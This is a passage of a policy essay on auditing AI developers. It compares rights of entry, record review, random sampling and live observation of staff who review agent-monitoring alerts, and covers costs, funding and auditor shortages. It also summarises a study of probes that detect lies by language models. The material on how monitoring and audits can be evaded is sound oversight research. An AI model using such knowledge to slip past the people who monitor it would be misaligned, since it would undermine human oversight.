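In three of the four industries, a company needs a licence, a charter or a mark of inspection from the government before it can do business. If the company refuses access, officials can withhold that permission without first proving how much harm the refusal did. AI developers need no such permission to train a model or use it internally, so a law has to rely on fines.

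The law does not always let auditors with a right of entry publish their findings. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public never learns most of what examiners find. Illinois gives auditors less access than bank examiners have, but anyone can read the report. A redacted public report is more useful than a thorough secret one for checking a public claim, such as the one about the alert desk, though the secret report might work just as well for getting the alerts read.

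### Should auditors have a right of entry?

AI law so far favours record review. The Commission asks for documents, Illinois auditors will get materials, and only a stalled bill mentions access to staff and systems. Access to records supports random inspection fairly well, because an auditor with a right to all necessary material can ask for the full list of alerts and draw a sample, but it hardly allows for live observation.

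The best argument for a legal right of entry is that auditors could stop worrying about being invited back. METR and Redwood Research admitted that this worry influenced what they wrote about the Hugging Face breach. A legal right would also cover developers that never volunteer for audits. Surprise visits probably depend on it too, since a company that can turn auditors away can use the time to prepare. A ban on warning people about inspections helps only if someone enforces it. The Upper Big Branch mine was subject to such a ban, but dispatchers still warned the foremen.

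Developers mainly object that auditors could reveal their secrets. This concern is serious because even a few overheard sentences could be very valuable to a competitor. Other industries have partial solutions. Federal law makes it a crime for drug inspectors to reveal trade secrets, and it exempts some material from inspection, such as pricing data and certain research data. Any research exemption for AI developers would have to be narrow, because much of the risk arises during research.

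An administration in a dispute with a developer over another matter could also send government inspectors repeatedly to put pressure on it. Giving licensed private auditors a right of entry instead would reduce this danger, though whoever grants the licences would still have some influence.

The US Constitution limits Congress's power to authorize inspections without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, including mining, but AI development would probably not count as one today. Surprise inspections would still be possible, because an inspector can get such a warrant by showing that the visit follows a neutral plan, such as a random draw, and can ask the judge for it without telling the company.

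A bigger obstacle for some of these governments is that developers' offices are outside their territory. Neither Illinois officials nor the Commission has a general power to enter an office in San Francisco, which may be one reason both rely on documents. The Food and Drug Administration has the same problem with factories in India, so it refuses imports from those that keep inspectors out. The EU could similarly make access a condition of selling a model in Europe, but that condition would not cover a model that a company uses only in its own American offices.

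An inspector would also need a standard to enforce. A meat inspector knows the signs of disease, but nobody has defined how carefully a reviewer must read an agent's transcript. A reviewer could skim 50 alerts in an hour, and an auditor watching would have no rule to cite. Illinois partly avoids this problem by holding each developer to its own framework, but a developer can then protect itself by promising less.

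A right to enter the building may also matter less at an AI developer than in a slaughterhouse, where the carcasses are all in one place. An AI developer's alerts are on servers, and the staff who review them may work from home. A legal right to log in at any time, draw a sample of alerts and speak privately with any reviewer would cover most of what an auditor needs to check how alerts are handled. The case for that right seems strong to me, and it doesn't depend on whether a government inspector should have a desk in the office. A right to enter would still help when staff settle matters in person, as they might at a release meeting.

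## What does each method cost?

Even a full right of access is of little use unless someone pays for the audit and qualified people have time to do it. Most of the published figures are about auditors. Developers have apparently not disclosed how many hours their own engineers, lawyers and security staff have spent on any audit.

### What each side pays for

An auditor pays for staff and computing. A developer pays for staff to answer questions, lawyers to check documents, and someone to supervise the visiting auditors. It may also have to delay other work, and it risks leaking secrets. Some costs arise once, such as those of negotiating the contract, vetting the auditors and teaching them how the systems work. Others recur with every alert the auditor reads or shift they watch.

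Record review has mainly running costs. The auditor spends most of the time reading, unless AI systems do the reading, as in the Hugging Face investigation, where computing cost about $400,000. Charnock and colleagues expect the developer's legal and other staff to search the documents for personal data and irrelevant material, which can slow the audit. The amount of work depends heavily on what the auditor requests. A list of when staff opened transcripts needs almost no redaction, while a year of chat messages could take a lawyer weeks to review.

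Re-performance, or repeating a developer's tests, can take even more resources. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that doing this thoroughly takes substantial time and computing. It adds that auditors more commonly repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a limit.

Live observation costs more to set up, and afterwards the main expense is staff time for both the auditor and the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that vetting auditors and issuing them laptops resembles the routine developers already have for new employees. But new employees don't usually need a companion, and if the developer insists on one for the auditor, each hour of observation also takes an hour of the companion's time.

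Choosing records at random adds almost nothing to the cost of reviewing them once the auditor has a complete list. Choosing visit days at random adds more, because the developer must keep passes, laptops and an escort available even on days when nobody comes.

The cost of exposing secrets is the hardest to estimate, since a leak is unlikely but could be very expensive. Working on site does not always increase the risk, because remote access sends passwords and keys over the internet, and thieves can get in through an auditor with weak security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. However, an auditor on site may overhear and remember secrets, which software cannot prevent.

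Some of what a developer spends on an audit may save it money elsewhere. Evidence from the audit can go into the reports on internal use that California requires, and the audit might prevent an incident. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face breach "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The breach shows that incidents can be expensive, but nobody knows whether an earlier audit would have prevented it.

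### The engagements of 2026

Most engagements so far have been small. The table lists those for which both the number of people and the length are public. Working time is the number of people multiplied by the length, and it excludes any off-site work.

| Engagement | People and length | Auditors' working time | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | One person, three weeks | 3 weeks | Not disclosed |
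| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach | Three people, six days | Just under 4 weeks | About $400,000 |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | 6 weeks | Not disclosed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | About 100 weeks, if all work full time | Not disclosed |

METR has also returned to Anthropic with a larger team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The announcement did not state what any of this would cost. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that METR would investigate four hacking incidents involving its models. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its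 AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that the investigation was planned to last eight weeks, with an option to continue.

Six people may still be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents an employee can see, and he contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Krell is commenting from outside, but the problem is realistic, because wider access gives an auditor more to read without giving them more time.

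Other industries give a rough sense of scale. A US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. At the Upper Big Branch mine, inspectors spent 265 to 530 hours a quarter on regular inspections, about the hours of half to one full-time person. The visits in the START trial cost a little over $4,000 each. An AI developer's systems change faster than any of these sites, so a developer of similar importance would probably need more people.

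### Reading for 100 hours or watching for 80

In the running example, staff left 100 of the 10,000 alerts unread. One auditor draws 300 alerts at random and checks them in 100 hours, assuming 20 minutes for each. If the records show which alerts nobody read, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unread alert.

A second auditor spends 80 hours beside the reviewers, over ten shifts. The desk handles about 370 alerts in that time, but the auditor sees staff handle only 200 because some screens are out of view. If staff leave 1 per cent of those unread, the auditor has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one lapse. But if reviewers are more careful while someone is watching, and the lapse rate falls to a quarter of its usual level, the chance drops to about 39 per cent.

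| Invented hours | Reading 300 alerts | Watching ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor learns the desk's systems (once) | 40 | 40 |
| Developer arranges the contract, vetting and laptops (once) | 60 | 100 |
| Auditor checks the alerts (each quarter) | 100 | 80 |
| Developer prepares records, or accompanies the auditor (each quarter) | 50 | 90 |
| Total for the first quarter | 250 | 310 |
| Total for each later quarter | 150 | 170 |

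The totals are close, so the methods differ mainly in what they achieve in those hours. To get back to 95 per cent despite the reviewers' extra care, the second auditor would have to watch about 1,200 alerts, taking 480 hours. A companion would spend another 480 hours. If all 100 lapses fell on three nights, ten randomly chosen shifts would have only about an 11 per cent chance of including one of those nights, while the sample of 300 alerts would do as well as before.

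The result depends on how completely the records show what happened. If they revealed only two thirds of the unread alerts, reading the records of 300 alerts would be about as good as watching reviewers handle 200 as they normally would. If they revealed one in six, it would be about as good as watching reviewers on their best behaviour. If the transcript server did not log openings and reviewers left no notes, 100 hours of reading might reveal nothing, and observation would be better even at 39 per cent.

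If the server logged each time a reviewer opened an alert, a program could find all 100 unread alerts in a day or two of work. The auditor's 100 hours would then be better spent checking whether reviewers judged the alerts correctly.

This comparison counts only one lapse, which the auditor knew to look for. Its biggest omission is unexpected findings. An observer might learn in a minute's conversation about an unwritten rule that explains dozens of unread alerts. An auditor reading transcripts might find an agent doing something alarming that has nothing to do with the reviewers. Nobody could calculate the probability of either discovery in advance, though the METR pilot suggests that an insider's view produces a fair number of unexpected findings.

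The comparison also assumes that every hour costs the same. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, or about $250 per working hour. At that rate, 100 hours of reading would cost $25,000 in salary, far less than the computing in the Hugging Face investigation cost. A trained observer with a checklist would presumably cost less per hour than a researcher who can red-team monitoring software.

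### Can more data make up for less access?

A developer that refuses one kind of access may offer the auditor more of something else, such as extra transcripts or free computing. Goyal and colleagues measured when such an exchange works. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out an audit task on another model. They then varied three resources:

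- **Access** started with the model's final answer, went on to its raw scores or probabilities, and then to its hidden layers, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
- **Data** meant the number of questions or transcripts the probe could use.
- **Computing** meant the size of the probe.

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people on average. The second task was to detect when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The third was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For the last two, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

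| Task | What more access did | What more data did | What more computing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between groups | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, with a fairly large probe | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Noticing swapped responses | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helped |
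| Detecting lies | First hidden layer added 0.13; deeper ones added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 |

An auditor who can ask the model enough questions could measure the gap between groups with little access to its internals, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers.

Swapped responses were the opposite case. Given only yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of questions, because a genuine "yes" and a borrowed one look the same. Adding the hidden layer closest to the input helped noticeably, plausibly because that layer still carries traces of the question that later layers have lost.

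Lie detection fell in between. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98. On Mistral, one of the four models, more data could make up for the missing layers, so how well data substitutes for hidden layers varies by model as well as by task.

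These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive. With the most data and full access, the probe scored 0.99 on that kind but averaged only 0.67 on others. On those other kinds, more data often made the score slightly worse, and in some cases so did more access, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor who obtains a lot of data about one kind of misconduct may therefore be little better at detecting other kinds.

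Goyal and colleagues tested models rather than companies' practices, so their results don't show how many interviews could replace a month of logs, or whether a longer visit could make up for a narrower scope. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers built for the experiment, and a better probe might have achieved more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documents, logs and the length of the audit to the list of resources, which would make the method much closer to an audit of the alert desk.

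Similarly, at the alert desk, no number of closing times can replace the server's list of when alerts opened. If a developer refuses to provide that list and offers three times as many closing times instead, the auditor should decline.

### Who should pay?

METR, the auditor with the most published figures, is funded mainly by donations. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a group of philanthropists, out of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. If all of its roughly 35 employees earned the highest advertised salary, $71 million would pay them for about four years. This estimate excludes computing, which may cost more than salaries if investigations like the one at OpenAI become common.

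Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* presents the same sum as $142 million a year, which is misleading because donors may spread a commitment over several years and don't have to repeat it. METR would have to raise much more money if AI companies stopped giving it free use of their models.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, but does not mention the companies' investors. Protos relays a claim, which it did not verify, that METR's support traces back to a philanthropist whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the money influenced any finding, but an auditor should disclose such links so that readers can take them into account.

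Developers could easily afford to pay. Protos gives Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion, and METR's $71 million is less than a hundredth of one per cent of that. It is harder to take developers' money without giving them influence over the audit. A developer that pays its auditor by the hour has a reason to keep the scope narrow, because each new line of inquiry adds to the bill. A fixed yearly levy on all leading developers would remove that reason, especially if someone else chose the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. US nuclear plants and national banks already pay for most of their supervision through fees, and they don't choose their inspectors.

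A levy would also give auditors a predictable income. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that "you need a viable business model for this." The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that the field can't reach the necessary size without a clear business model. The levy should cover computing costs as well as salaries, so that auditors no longer rely on free credits from the companies they audit.

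### Too few people

Money alone would not produce enough auditors. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds, Business Standard reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates, but it is written for METR's donors. Both accounts can be true if many people apply but few have the combination of skills METR needs.

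The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, based on a headcount of 35. Similar teams at five developers would take 30 people, leaving almost nobody to test new models or investigate incidents. Watching an alert desk around the clock would be even more demanding, since its 21 weekly shifts would take at least five full-time observers. At that rate, seven desks would occupy METR's entire staff.

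Continuous presence is therefore not yet realistic everywhere if it means always having an expert in the room. A permanent right of access is cheaper. A developer could vet an auditor, issue a laptop and open the accounts once, and the auditor could then use them for one day a week, or for a whole month after an incident. This avoids repeated set-up costs and doesn't require the auditor to be there full time.

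Auditors could also divide the work by skill. Checking whether flawed training is likely to produce a deceptive model may take someone as skilled as the developer's senior researchers, but a less specialized observer can note whether a reviewer opens a transcript. LOSA's observers were mostly working pilots who trained for several days, and people who have reviewed alerts elsewhere could probably learn to observe reviewers about as quickly. An expert would then have to examine only the cases that puzzled the observers.

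Banning auditors from working for another developer for a year protects secrets, but it worsens the shortage of auditors by making the job less attractive to people whom developers also want to hire. The levy could fund auditors' pay during that year, which would make each auditor more expensive but might persuade more people to apply.
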